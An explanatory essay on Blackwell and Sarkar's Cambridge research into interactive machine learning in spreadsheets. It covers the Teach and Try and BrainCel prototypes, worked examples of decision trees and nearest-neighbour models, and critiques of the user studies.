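# Alan Blackwell and Advait Sarkar on interactive machine learning in spreadsheets

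## What problem were Blackwell and Sarkar trying to solve?

Interactive machine learning in spreadsheets lets people build statistical models from their own data by selecting cells, without writing code or studying statistics. Advait Sarkar developed the approach between 2013 and 2016 as a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, working with Alan Blackwell and two other supervisors. The group built two spreadsheet prototypes, Teach and Try (2014) and BrainCel (2015), and tested them mostly on people with no statistical background. In his later book *Moral Codes* (2024), Blackwell argues for software that people can read and instruct, in place of AI that they cannot inspect. The spreadsheet work looks like an early attempt at such software.

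### The people and the thesis

Blackwell is Professor of Interdisciplinary Design at Cambridge, and much of his research concerns programming languages for people who do not program for a living. His home page lists Torino, a language of physical pieces designed to include children with visual disabilities, and the Media Cubes, tangible blocks for programming networked devices. The page now carries the motto "designing alternatives to AI".

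Sarkar took his first degrees in computer science at Cambridge and finished his doctorate there in 2016. He names as his joint supervisors Blackwell, Mateja Jamnik of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, and Martin Spott of BT, the British telecommunications company. *Teach and Try* (Sarkar, Blackwell and colleagues, 2014) and *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) both acknowledge a studentship that BT sponsored under a scheme of the EPSRC, a public funder of British science, and a second studentship from the Computer Laboratory. These are the main papers on the two prototypes, and Sarkar is first author of both, so the ideas should not be credited to Blackwell alone. According to Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, the two men started a master's course called "Interaction with Machine Learning" in 2017, and they have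 taught together since.

The thesis, "Interactive analytical modelling", is dated 2016, and the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory issued it as a technical report in 2018. "Analytical modelling" is Sarkar's term for analysing data by means of machine learning. He asked whether anyone could build tools for it, and then whether non-experts would find such tools useful. One of his two case studies dealt with spreadsheets and the other with time series, meaning measurements repeated over time. He drew four design principles from them:

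- Users should be able to start without first learning any abstractions.
- The software should handle complicated steps by rules of thumb.
- Expertise should grow through repeated work with several views of the same thing.
- The software should show information about the model, such as how confident it is, so that working with it becomes a kind of dialogue.

### Rows, models and predictions

A small table can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In the Teach and Try study, participants imagined they were a maths teacher grading an exam, where 75 or above earns an A, 50 to 74 a B, and 49 or below a C. The scores in the table are made up.

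| Row | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | A |
| 2 | 78 | A |
| 3 | 62 | B |
| 4 | 54 | B |
| 5 | 40 | C |
| 6 | 66 | (empty) |

Each row is one student. The grade is the target value, which the teacher wants the computer to supply, and the score is the only information it can use. The teacher vouches for rows 1 to 5, which make up the training set. An algorithm uses them to infer a model, which is a rule that predicts one value in a row from the others. The teacher never types in the grading scheme. A decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions about the columns, might use the rule "above 70, A; above 47, B; otherwise C", with each boundary halfway between the nearest training scores. It would correctly predict a B for row 6.

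The same model would give an A to a student who scored 72, but that score is a B under the teacher's scheme. No training row falls between 62 and 78, so the data don't determine where the boundary between B and A lies. Adding examples from that range would correct the error.

A model can also fail by overfitting, which means fitting its training examples too closely. Suppose the teacher had mistakenly typed an A in row 4. A tree with enough questions could reproduce the mistake by giving an A to scores close to 54. It would then match all five training rows but misgrade the next student who scored 55. An overfitted model has learned accidents of the training set along with the pattern, so it does worse on new rows. In 2015, Sarkar and colleagues named overfitting as one of the pitfalls of large, noisy datasets that their first prototype had not addressed.

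### General tools for experts, easy tools for one job

In 2014, someone who wanted to model their own data could use Weka, a data-mining package, or scikit-learn, a Python programming library. Both work on many kinds of data, such as exam grades, sales or bird sightings, but Sarkar and colleagues judged that they were designed for professional statisticians and computer scientists. Meanwhile, many people without that training were using machine learning every day through email filters and recommender systems. Marking a message as junk supplies a training example and takes no expertise, but a spam filter can only be trained to recognise spam. The group wanted a tool as general as Weka that people could train as easily as a spam filter.

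The motivation was partly social. In *Spreadsheet interfaces for usable machine learning*, a two-page paper from 2015, Sarkar pointed out that people in retail, education, transport and sport often have data worth modelling but no access to a data scientist. He thought this was opening new digital divides between those who could model their data and those who could not. He acknowledged that a data scientist needs years of higher education and then years of experience in a particular field, and that "no amount of clever interface design" could replace either. The aim was to let a wider range of people deal with data problems that had been out of their reach.

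I think this concession matters when reading the earlier paper, in which Sarkar and colleagues offered neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines to users with no statistical training.

 Being able to run a support vector machine does not tell anyone whether it suits their data.

Software companies had already begun adding such features to spreadsheets. Flash Fill, in Microsoft Excel, completes a column after the user types a few examples, such as surnames taken from full names. Sarkar called it a "black box" because the user never sees the model or its parameters, and noted that it only manipulates text. An Oracle add-in offered statistical prediction, but it put its results in a separate sheet from the data and had users specify variables through a series of dialogue boxes. Sarkar and colleagues thought it unusable without knowledge of statistics. Sarkar judged Microsoft's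 Azure ML and Google's Smart Autofill, which appeared after Teach and Try, similarly. He gave no user tests of these products, so his judgement rests on his reading of their design.

### Why a spreadsheet

End-user programming is programming that people who are not professional programmers do for their own work. Writing spreadsheet formulas is the most common example. An accountant who writes a formula to add up a column of expenses has written a small program, which runs again whenever the figures change.

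Interactive machine learning means building a model in short cycles. In the typical pattern, which Sarkar (2016) described on a conference poster, the user repeatedly chooses examples and labels them. In Crayons, an early system by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, the user scribbles on part of a photograph to mark it as, say, a hand, and the software builds a classifier that separates hands from background. Other researchers had applied the idea to composing music and sorting email.

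Sarkar treated interactive machine learning as a case of end-user programming in which users determine what the software will do by choosing examples instead of writing formulas. If that is right, the spreadsheet is an obvious place to try it, and he was surprised that researchers had paid so little attention to the combination. Spreadsheet users already know how to arrange data in rows and columns and select a block of cells, so they can use a selection to show the software which rows to learn from, without needing a new notation.

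This choice means that both prototypes need a tidy table, with one case per row and one attribute per column. Many real spreadsheets have subtotals halfway down, notes in the margin or two tables side by side, and their owners would have to clean them up first.

### Data analysis as a form of programming

Sarkar, Blackwell and colleagues made the broader argument in *Visual Analytics as End-User Programming*, a paper for a workshop on the psychology of programming in January 2015. Visual analytics is the analysis of data through interactive charts and other displays. The paper starts from the observation that analysts who do this are already programming. They write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and set up charts in commercial packages such as Tableau. Some write statistical scripts in R, and fewer use machine-learning libraries in Python or Java.

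Blackwell and Sarkar argue that the last of these is so hard because the data sits in a text file or a database, the program is in another document, and the results appear as text in a console window. Users have to understand all three representations, and how they connect, to make sense of the output. People who cannot do this fall back on trial and error. Their example is an analyst with many time series who wants to find groups that behave alike. The analyst cannot write a clustering program, so they chart one aggregate after another in Excel or Tableau, hoping to spot a pattern.

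They proposed bringing the program closer to the visualisation of its results, ideally until the visualisation itself became the programming language. One of their two examples was Teach and Try, where data, instructions and predictions share a single grid. The other was Gatherminer, the time-series prototype from Sarkar's thesis, which displays each series as a row of coloured cells, one for each point in time. It reorders the rows to put similar series next to each other.

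To do the reordering, the software needs a measure of how far apart two series *a* and *b* are:

distance(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| · e^(−|i − j|)

Here *a*ᵢ is the value of the first series at moment *i*, and *b*ⱼ is the value of the second at moment *j*. The exponential term shrinks as the two moments move apart, so differences between values close together in time count most. Gatherminer looks for the row order that minimises the sum of distances between neighbours. Patches of colour then appear where a group of series rises or falls together. Instead of writing a query or a script, the user draws around a patch, and the software builds a decision tree to find which attributes of the series distinguish the selected region from the rest. A manager might learn that two sales districts account for most of the patch.

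The argument is more persuasive about notation than about statistics. Putting everything in one grid spares the user from learning three representations, but the user still has to know that five examples may be too few, or that a pattern can arise by chance. Sarkar and colleagues wrote cautiously that they hoped to reduce the programming knowledge analysts need, and only "potentially" the domain knowledge.

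### Control, attention and the user's picture of the machine

Making a notation easier does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Blackwell and Sarkar had taken up this problem at the start of Sarkar's doctorate in a talk, *Usability Issues in mixed initiative visual analytics*, about systems in which either the user or the software can take the next step. Sarkar lists the talk in *Publications & related shenanigans* under a British Computer Society conference of December 2013.

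They first separated two things that designers tend to run together. A mental model is the user's idea of what is going on inside the machine and how to get it to do what they want. A user model is the reverse, a statistical estimate inside the software of what the user wants. Their illustration was a typed command, "rm -rf", which deletes files without asking for confirmation. Let *R* stand for the user typing it and *D* for the user wanting to delete everything. Bayes' rule then gives

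P(*D* | *R*) = P(*R* | *D*) · P(*D*) / P(*R*)

When a user types a command to erase all their files, the probability that they mean it depends on how likely someone who wanted to do that would be to type the command, how common that wish is, and how often people type the command for any reason. If few people ever want to erase all their files, it may be reasonable for the software to treat the command as a likely mistake. The user can't see this calculation, so they may think the software is wrong.

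A second concern was whether people feel in control. One example was "semantic pointing", in which the software helps the mouse pointer towards a likely target. The slide on control has the labels "user choice", "gravity" and "delusion/paranoia symptoms". The worry seems to be that when unrequested help is too strong, people feel that something else is moving their hand.

In another part of the talk, Blackwell and Sarkar treated attention as the scarce resource when people use computers to get work done. Building a statistical model takes attention now, which is an investment if the model will save effort later. It also carries a risk, which they defined as the probability that the choice will demand further attention, since a wrong model can take a long time to unravel.

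As an invented example, suppose that grading by hand takes the teacher ten minutes, setting up a model takes two, and fixing the results of a bad model takes twenty. With a one-in-ten chance of a bad model, the expected time is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 minutes, so the model is worth building. With an even chance, it is 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 minutes, so the teacher should grade by hand. But a newcomer doesn't know which situation they are in, and finding out also takes attention. Blackwell and Sarkar asked whether users would ever create new abstractions under such conditions, and why they should. They proposed keeping the initial effort small, by offering guidance when it fits what the user is already doing, and making sure that the effort is rewarded.

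## How can someone without statistics train a model in a spreadsheet?

Teach and Try lets people build a model using two buttons. A teacher who has graded half a class selects the students whose grades are right and presses "Teach". The teacher then selects the empty cells in the grade column and presses "Try", and the software fills them in. Sarkar and colleagues wanted it to require only ordinary spreadsheet skills.

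### What each selection tells the software

1. The user selects some rows they trust and presses "Teach". The software adds them to the training set and marks their cells with green text, a faint green background and a tick.
2. The user selects cells in a single column and presses "Try". The software takes that column as the target and all the other columns as features, meaning the information it can use to make the prediction.
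3. The software trains a model on the taught rows and applies it to the rows that contain the selected cells.
4. If a selected cell is empty, the software writes its prediction there. If the cell already has a value, the software leaves the value alone, colours the cell between green and red according to how far the value departs from the prediction, and adds a question mark.

The edges of the selection replace the Oracle add-in's dialogue boxes. If the user selects cells in column *j*, the software looks for the function *f* that best satisfies *x*ⱼ ≈ *f*(the other columns) in the taught rows, then computes *f* for each selected row. The software trains the model only when the user presses "Try", so the same taught rows can be used to estimate any column. For example, a teacher who selected scores instead of grades would get scores estimated from grades.

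However, the user can't leave a column out. If the sheet also listed student numbers, the software would treat them as a feature, and with so few rows the model might pick up a chance pattern in them. Sarkar later proposed letting users select which columns to include to avoid this. Users can also press "Try" on rows they have already taught, but a column of green cells there is little evidence that the model works on new rows, because the software fitted the model to those same values.

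The prototype took four kinds of model from Weka:

- a C4.5 decision tree
- simple linear regression, which fits a straight line
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between groups
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a type of neural network

Sarkar and colleagues suggested that software could often choose a model for a beginner based on the selected cells. For instance, a column of grades needs a model that predicts categories. They did not explain how the prototype chose the model during their study, but the grading example used a decision tree.

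### Grading a class, and checking a colleague

Suppose the teacher from the earlier example (A from 75, B from 50, C below that) teaches the five graded rows in that table, plus a row for another student who scored 31 and got a C. The taught scores are then 90 and 78 (A), 62 and 54 (B), and 40 and 31 (C).

C4.5 has to find the boundaries from these six rows. As Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, explains, it sorts the scores and considers a cut halfway between each neighbouring pair. To compare the cuts, it measures how mixed the grades are in a group of rows:

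Info = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of rows with grade *j*. With two rows of each grade, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A cut at 47 leaves two Cs on one side (0 bits) and two Bs and two As on the other (1 bit). The weighted average is 4/6 × 1 = 0.67 bits, so the cut removes 0.92 bits of uncertainty. A cut at 58, which splits the Bs, removes only 0.67 bits. The tree therefore cuts at 47, and then at 70 to separate the Bs from the As.

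Weka makes one more adjustment, lowering each cut to the nearest taught score below it. The final rule is "above 62, A; above 40, B; otherwise C". Applied to six more students, it gives these results:

| Score | Grade under the scheme | Grade the software fills in |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | A | A |
| 72 | B | A |
| 66 | B | A |
| 58 | B | B |
| 45 | C | B |
| 33 | C | C |

In the earlier example, the tree's cut stayed at 70, so it graded the 66 correctly. Weka's tree gives too high a grade to every whole-number score from 41 to 49 and from 63 to 74. It still matches all six taught rows, so the teacher gets no warning of these errors.

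Four more examples would fix it: a 49 with a C, a 50 with a B, a 74 with a B and a 75 with an A. But only someone who already knew the boundaries would think to choose those students, and that person could write a formula instead. People who need a model don't know the rule, so they can't tell which examples are missing. The difficulty grows with the size of the sheet, and Teach and Try did not solve it for large, noisy datasets.

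The same gap does more harm when the teacher uses the software to check existing grades. In this version of the task, participants imagined that a new colleague had graded the later part of the class, and they had to find out whether the colleague understood the scheme. They taught the software the earlier, correct grades and pressed "Try" on the colleague's. The software colours categories such as grades either green for a match or red for a mismatch. For numbers, the shade depends on the percentage error.

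Suppose a student scored 72, which should earn a B, but the model predicts an A. The cell turns red if the colleague gives a B and green if the colleague gives an A, so a teacher who trusted the colours would reject the correct grade and accept the wrong one.

### A study method that began with champagne

To test the prototype, the group adapted a method that Blackwell had helped to invent ten years earlier. In *Champagne Prototyping* (2004), Blackwell, Burnett and Peyton Jones asked whether Excel users would understand a cell that held a matrix, or grid of numbers, instead of a single value. The Excel team doubted it. The researchers had already built three prototypes, but each was either too costly to develop or too crude to test on anyone.

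For their fourth attempt, they pasted pictures of matrices over the cells of a working copy of Excel and hid a line of text that looked like a formula under each picture. Participants could click around and read the "formulas". Changing a value would have had no effect, but none of the participants tried to, and none noticed the trick.

Blackwell did the interviews himself. He wanted experts in financial modelling, whose time was worth far more than the few pounds usually paid to student volunteers, so he turned up at their offices unannounced with a bottle of champagne. He showed each expert the doctored spreadsheet without explaining it and asked whether the new feature was self-explanatory. He and Burnett then independently classified every statement the participants made, partly by whether it concerned the costs, risks and rewards of investing attention. Blackwell returned to that idea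 in his 2013 talk with Sarkar. Blackwell and colleagues recruited six people but left one out of the analysis because he used only simple sums. The other five all understood the feature, most without a hint. The researchers had budgeted about five days' work and £100.

The method suits the narrow question of whether people grasp an idea when they see it in use. Teach and Try was a working tool, so Sarkar and colleagues could also have people use it after watching a demonstration. They recruited a different kind of participant too, with 21 volunteers who were mostly administrative staff at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory and BT Research. Thirteen knew the basics of spreadsheets but had no background in statistics or machine learning, and the other eight had come across some statistical concepts before.

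Three of the seven small tasks involved filling in missing values, three involved checking existing ones, and one combined the two. The experimenter demonstrated one filling task and one checking task. Participants did the other five themselves and, after each one, explained what they had done. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

### What the participants did and said

Participants were faster the second time they did a given type of task. The median gain was 2.9 seconds, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.004). The mean gain was 33.6 seconds, but a few extreme times distorted it. Sarkar and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that people learn the technique quickly. That seems fair for the sequence of selections and clicks, but someone can get faster at pressing "Teach" and "Try" without understanding the model any better.

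They found no significant difference in speed between the novices and the more experienced participants, and suggested that the software was equally usable for both. The result doesn't establish that, because a study with thirteen people in one group and eight in the other can easily miss a real difference. To argue for equality, they would have needed to estimate the difference and show that even the largest plausible value was too small to matter.

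The paper also reports how long people took but not how often they got the right answer. The BrainCel study provided some evidence on accuracy a year later. Sarkar and colleagues had seven people from humanities departments use the same two-step interface without the new visualisations, and all seven filled in their spreadsheets correctly.

After the tasks, the experimenter asked how the computer might be doing this, and the analysis covers only the thirteen novices' answers. Six answers were in everyday language, for instance that the software "spotted patterns" or "accumulates experience". Three used mathematical terms such as correlation, and three drew on familiar technology, such as complicated spreadsheet formulas or database queries. The other three described something close to nearest-neighbour prediction, with one participant saying that the computer "checks to see if there is a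 precedent". Sarkar and colleagues thought this might be one of the most intuitive kinds of machine learning, and BrainCel later used it.

None of the four models in Teach and Try worked by looking up precedents, so those three answers were wrong about the mechanism. But the participants understood that the software took trusted examples and applied them to new cases. Sarkar and colleagues claimed only that the answers showed that people appreciated the method enough to use it with more confidence than if its behaviour had seemed unpredictable.

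The experimenter then asked why the computer might make mistakes. The novices gave these reasons:

| Reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | 7 |
| Wrong or contradictory examples | 7 |
| Categories that overlap | 4 |
| Exceptional cases | 3 |
| An unsuitable method | 3 |
| Relevant factors missing from the data | 3 |

These are good answers. One participant's remark, "What you taught it didn't cover it", explains exactly what went wrong with the student with 72. But participants learned from the question that the computer could be wrong and were invited to think of reasons. Nobody had asked them this before they used the software, and office staff know that bad data gives bad results, so some may already have had these ideas.

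Explaining an error on request is also easier than noticing one. No task gave the thirteen participants a faulty model to see whether they would catch it. A simple test would leave a gap in the taught scores, as in the example above, and ask participants to judge a colleague who had correctly given a 72 a B. Someone who understood the software's limits would question the red cell.

### Better ways to point at the data

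The most common mistakes concerned the "Try" selection. In three cases, participants selected the whole of each row they wanted to predict, because they had just done the same for "Teach". In two cases, they selected every cell in the row except the one to be predicted, as if telling the computer to try using this data. Both guesses were reasonable, since nothing on the screen shows that "Teach" selects the data to learn from while "Try" selects the cells to fill in.

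The button names made this worse, because the user does the teaching but the computer does the trying. The confusion passed after the first task, and Sarkar and colleagues proposed "Train" and "Test" or "Learn" and "Apply" as alternatives. BrainCel's buttons are labelled "Learn" and "guess", both things the computer does.

They also suggested reversing the order, so that the user would press a button first and then paint regions of the spreadsheet as training or test data. The user would then know what a selection meant before making it. Sarkar was still considering this in 2015. He wrote that selecting cells worked well but might not be the best method, and he planned controlled experiments to compare the options.

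*Human–Machine Collaboration for Democratizing Data Science* (Gautrais, Dauxais and colleagues, 2020), from KU Leuven in Belgium, describes VisualSynth, a system that makes much more use of colour. Users specify a task by colouring parts of a spreadsheet. For a prediction, blue marks the column to predict, green marks the columns to base the prediction on, and red marks rows to ignore. If the user colours nothing green, the software uses every column that isn't blue. If nothing is blue, it tries to fill every empty cell. An automated tool then chooses and trains the model.

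Their example is an ice-cream company with some of its August sales figures missing. The software first proposes to predict August sales from June sales and whether the shop made a profit. Profit is related to August sales, but it is blank in the same rows, so it can't help predict the missing figures. The user removes the green marking from the profit column and adds it to July, and the software fills in the missing figures. Users of Teach and Try could not make that correction.

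The two systems also treat unmarked rows differently. Teach and Try learns only from rows that the user has vouched for, whereas VisualSynth learns from every usable row that the user hasn't coloured red. VisualSynth's approach saves work on a long sheet, but any error the user misses becomes part of the training data.

VisualSynth can also rearrange an untidy table, which users of Teach and Try had to do themselves. The user gives cells the same colour to show that they belong in one row, and the software works out how to transform the rest. The disadvantage is that the meaning of a colour depends on the task. When the user is grouping rows, for example, a shared colour means that the rows belong to the same group.

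Gautrais and colleagues illustrated all this with worked examples and did not run a user study. They cited the BrainCel paper for their claim that beginners can easily handle coloured sketches. But in both Cambridge prototypes, users selected cells and pressed buttons, and the software did the colouring. Those studies offer some evidence that beginners can read colours in a spreadsheet, but they did not test whether beginners can use colours to give instructions.

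## How does BrainCel show users what the model has learned?

Users of Teach and Try could not tell which examples were missing from the training set. BrainCel, the 2015 prototype, keeps the two-button technique and adds displays of the model around the spreadsheet. Sarkar and colleagues wanted users to be able to judge the model's quality, choose good training rows and find out why the software had made a particular guess.

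### Guessing from the nearest rows

Rows that the user has taught with the "Learn" button get blue row numbers. When the user presses "guess" to fill an empty cell, BrainCel uses k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which finds the *k* training rows most similar to the row with the gap. The most similar rows are those at the shortest Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of columns. For two rows *a* and *b* with *n* columns to compare, it is

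d(*a*, *b*) = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)²)

If the empty cell is in a column of numbers, BrainCel fills in the average of the neighbours' values. If the column holds categories, it fills in the most common one. It distinguishes the two kinds of column by checking whether the contents can be read as numbers, so it would wrongly average categories coded as numbers. For example, neighbours in categories 1, 1 and 3 would produce a guess of 1.67.

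A small example shows how the method works and where it fails. It is based on the Iris dataset, a standard set of measurements of three species of flower, but the rows and the choice of *k* = 3 are only illustrative. The user has taught the model four flowers and wants the species of a fifth, which is actually a setosa and has a petal 1.5 cm long and 0.3 cm wide.

| Taught row | Petal length (cm) | Petal width (cm) | Species | Distance from the fifth flower |
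|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.4 | versicolor | 3.38 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.7 | versicolor | 3.77 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.9 | virginica | 3.94 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | setosa | 0.14 |

The three nearest rows are 4, 1 and 2, so the vote is two to one for versicolor. The guess is wrong even though the training set contains an almost identical setosa, because one setosa row gets only one of the three votes. If the user teaches the model two more setosas, at (1.3, 0.2) and (1.6, 0.3), all three nearest neighbours are setosas and the guess is right.

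The guess would have been right from the start with *k* = 1, but BrainCel's users could not change *k* or give some columns more weight than others. Sarkar and colleagues left both controls for future work. The omission matters because k-NN looks simpler than it is. In mathbabe's *k nearest neighbors dangerously simple* (2013), Cathy O'Neil considered a website that sorts its customers into big, medium and small spenders, and warned that people can misuse even this algorithm if they don't understand it. One problem is that columns can have different units. If a shop records customers' ages in years and their spending in pence, a £1 difference in spending counts as much as a hundred years of age, unless the software rescales the columns. Sarkar and colleagues do not mention rescaling.

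### What the row colours measure

BrainCel colours each row according to its mean distance from its *k* nearest training rows. It treats a short distance as high confidence, shown in green, and a long distance as low confidence, shown in red. The greens are lighter than the reds, so they attract less attention and people with red-green colour blindness can tell the two apart. A miniature of the whole sheet, to the left of the spreadsheet, lets a user spot a red patch hundreds of rows away, hover over it to read the rows, and click to go there.

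In the example, the fifth flower starts with a mean distance of (0.14 + 3.38 + 3.77) / 3 = 2.43. That is large for measurements like these, so the row shows red. Teaching the model the two extra setosas cuts the distance to 0.16, and the row turns green. The colour first draws the user's attention to a wrong guess, then confirms that the new examples helped. Sarkar and colleagues based this use of colour on experiments by Alex Groce and others, who had found that a model's confidence is a good guide to which of its outputs people should test.

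A red row can mean that the training set has too few examples of its kind, or that the row is an outlier. If a species has too few examples, adding more will help the model learn it. But a petal length of 15 cm is probably a typo for 1.5, and the user should correct it rather than add the row to the training set.

Green is easier to misread. A flower at (4.9, 1.6) lies in the region where versicolor and virginica meet. Its nearest neighbours are rows 2, 1 and 3, at distances of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.36. The mean is 0.26, so the row looks green, even though one of the three neighbours is a virginica. The colour shows how close the neighbours are but not whether they agree, so it can reassure users where two categories overlap and mistakes are likely. BrainCel already had the votes, and a second mark for "two out of three" would have shown the disagreement.

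### Why was this value guessed?

BrainCel draws the model as a network below the spreadsheet. Each dot is a row, with lines to its *k* nearest neighbours in the training set, and a longer line means a greater distance. The layout treats the lines somewhat like springs, pulling similar rows together. Horizontal and vertical position have no meaning of their own. Sarkar and colleagues gave up readable axes because users need only proximity to follow k-NN, and proximity can be drawn however many columns the data has. The line lengths are approximate, since a flat drawing usually can't preserve every distance between rows with many columns.

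To find out why BrainCel guessed a row's value, the user looks at which other rows that row's dot connects to. The misclassified setosa would have one very short line to the setosa in the training set and two long lines to versicolors. A user who looked up those rows could see the error and how to fix it. The network also helps with the flower at (4.9, 1.6), but the dots use the spreadsheet's confidence colours, with training rows in blue, so the user has to look up the species of the flower's neighbours.

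The overall shape shows how the model develops. When Sarkar and colleagues taught BrainCel the Iris data one species at a time, a single cluster split into two, then three.

### Comparing the taught rows with the whole sheet

For each column, BrainCel charts the values in the training set against the values in the whole spreadsheet. In one of the paper's examples, the chart for species shows that the user has put too few versicolor flowers in the training set. But if the spreadsheet leaves out a species, a training set can match the spreadsheet perfectly and still be useless for that species.

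Two line graphs then track progress over the session. The one labelled "Discrepancy" adds up, over all the columns, the Hellinger distance between the taught values and the overall values. In its standard form, the Hellinger distance between two distributions *p* and *q* is

H(*p*, *q*) = √(1 − Σᵥ √(*p*ᵥ *q*ᵥ))

where *p*ᵥ and *q*ᵥ are the shares of value *v* in each. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. The other graph, labelled "confusion", plots the mean distance to the nearest training rows, averaged over every row in the sheet. Lower is better on both. Hovering over a point brings up the action that produced it, so a user can trace a sudden rise to a particular edit. Sarkar and colleagues left the vertical axes unlabelled to encourage people to watch the direction and ignore the exact values.

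The two lines can move in opposite directions. Suppose the three species are equally common in the whole sheet:

| | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Hellinger distance from the whole sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sheet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First four taught rows | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.12 |
| After two more setosas | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.15 |

For the first four rows, the sum of the square roots is 0.9856, so the distance is √(1 − 0.9856) = 0.12. Adding the two setosas to the training set corrects the wrong guess and lowers "confusion", but setosas then make up half of the set, so the distance for the species column rises. The petal columns also contribute to the total. If BrainCel sorted each petal measurement into two bands, small for the setosas and large for the rest, the sum over all three columns would rise from 0.25 to 0.39.

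After the same click, a user would see one graph improve and the other get worse. Both are correct, because one measures closeness and the other measures balance. Teaching the model one more versicolor and two more virginicas would reduce the species distance to zero, but the screen doesn't show users how to weigh the two graphs against each other.

Another weakness of the "confusion" line is that adding a training row can never raise it, even if the row is wrong. A new row either replaces a more distant neighbour or makes no difference. For example, "confusion" could fall after a user adds a virginica mislabelled as setosa.

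### Seven people thinking aloud

Sarkar and colleagues tested BrainCel with seven people from humanities departments at Cambridge, after screening out anyone who had studied statistics or machine learning. Each participant received two spreadsheets with empty cells, one from the Iris data and one from the Zoo data, which classifies animals by features such as feathers and number of legs. They filled the gaps while thinking aloud, using only the plain spreadsheet and its two buttons for the first task, as in Teach and Try, and all the displays for the second. All seven filled in both sheets correctly in under 45 minutes.

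Everyone succeeded at both tasks, so the results can't show whether the displays made people more accurate. The researchers were more interested in where people got stuck. They used a list of learning barriers that Andrew Ko and colleagues had devised for people learning to program and Todd Kulesza and colleagues had applied to people correcting a text classifier. Two researchers coded the transcripts sentence by sentence. When they compared their coding of one complete 40-minute transcript, they agreed on 83% of the codes that either had applied.

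| Barrier | How the user is stuck | Frequency with the displays |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Unsure what they are trying to do | Higher |
| Selection | Knows the goal but not which tool to use | Lower |
| Use | Knows the tool but not how to use it | Higher |
| Coordination | Can't make the tools work together | Lower |
| Understanding | Acts as planned but the result is a surprise | Higher |

The question "Can I select these to learn?" reflected a selection barrier. One coordination barrier arose when a participant deleted the wrong guesses, tried again and got the same wrong answers. Deleting a guess does not change the training set, so k-NN produces the same guesses again. People met design barriers when they had to decide how to handle a wrong guess, such as by teaching more rows, removing some, or correcting the guess and then teaching the corrected row.

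Three of the five barriers became more frequent with the displays, but Sarkar and colleagues thought this was a good sign because the questions had become more sophisticated. Without the displays, one participant asked why a row was misclassified. With them, the same person said, "It's gotten that correct, but why is it still not confident about it?" BrainCel guesses the species from the neighbours' votes but chooses the colour from their distances, so a correct guess can still show low confidence if the neighbours are all far away.

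I find this reading plausible, but the study can't establish it. Sarkar and colleagues said seven people were too few for statistical comparisons. Participants also always used the full interface second, so practice could explain some of the differences. In the Teach and Try study, confusion about what to select had passed after the first task, without any new displays. The explanation also fits too many outcomes, since both fewer barriers and more barriers of a better kind would count as progress. Sarkar proposed studying whether some barriers are "higher" than others. In a fair test, half the participants would start with the full interface, and the people grading the questions wouldn't know which version prompted each one.

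Users often went back and forth between the spreadsheet and the network to work out why a guess was wrong, which is what the network was for. They typically taught BrainCel one row at a time and had it guess one cell at a time, so that they could see the effect of each change. They also commonly corrected a wrong guess, taught BrainCel the corrected row and checked whether other wrong guesses had become correct. Sarkar and colleagues suggested that guesses should update automatically, as formulas do, to save this effort.

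Participants also strongly preferred adding rows to removing them. Adding rows works when examples are missing but is a poor way to deal with a bad one. With *k* = 3, a mislabelled row still votes wherever it is among the three nearest neighbours, and the user needs two good rows nearby to outvote it. The "confusion" line doesn't show that removing the row would be better. The study didn't test how people cope with such errors in large, noisy data, although this problem had led the group to build BrainCel. The standard Iris dataset has 150 rows and Zoo has 101.

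### Is k-NN too easy a case?

k-NN is one of the easiest kinds of model to draw, because each guess comes directly from a handful of rows and BrainCel only has to show them. A neural network's guesses can't be traced to a few rows in this way, because training spreads the influence of every example over many numerical weights. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) also describes k-NN as traceable, but adds that people largely abandoned the method as datasets grew, because finding the nearest points took too much computation. BrainCel might therefore have shown only that an unusually transparent model is easy to explain.

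Sarkar and colleagues acknowledged that the network view suited k-NN particularly well. They suggested designing a different display for each kind of model, as Kulesza and colleagues had done with bar charts for one type of text classifier, or explaining other models as though they were k-NN. With the second approach, for example, the software would use a neural network to make the guess but show the most similar training rows as the reason, so users would have to learn only one kind of display.

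However, the picture could be false. In the earlier grading example, Weka's decision tree gives a B to a student who scored 41. The three nearest taught scores are 40 and 31, both Cs, and 54, a B, so a majority vote gives a C. A k-NN explanation of the tree's answer would therefore show the teacher evidence for a C. That might be a useful warning that something is wrong, but it would not explain how the tree reached a B.

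The objection doesn't apply to much of BrainCel, however. The charts of taught data and the "Discrepancy" line depend only on which rows the user has taught, so they would look the same with any model. Software could also compute the distance to the nearest training rows even if the model were a neural network. Sarkar used the term "metamodel" for this sort of information about a model, such as its confidence or how well its examples represent each category. He first set out the idea in a 2015 paper, *Confidence, command, complexity*. In *Publications & related shenanigans*, he now describes that paper as an early sketch and sends readers to the third chapter of his thesis for a better version.

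Sarkar later became more doubtful about explaining the models themselves. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), he argued that explanation may never catch up with the growing size of models, and that people may not be able to expect a reason for every prediction. He thought this was less of a problem than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. In BrainCel, by contrast, the lines in the network lead to the actual rows behind a guess.

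### Learning from the model's mistakes

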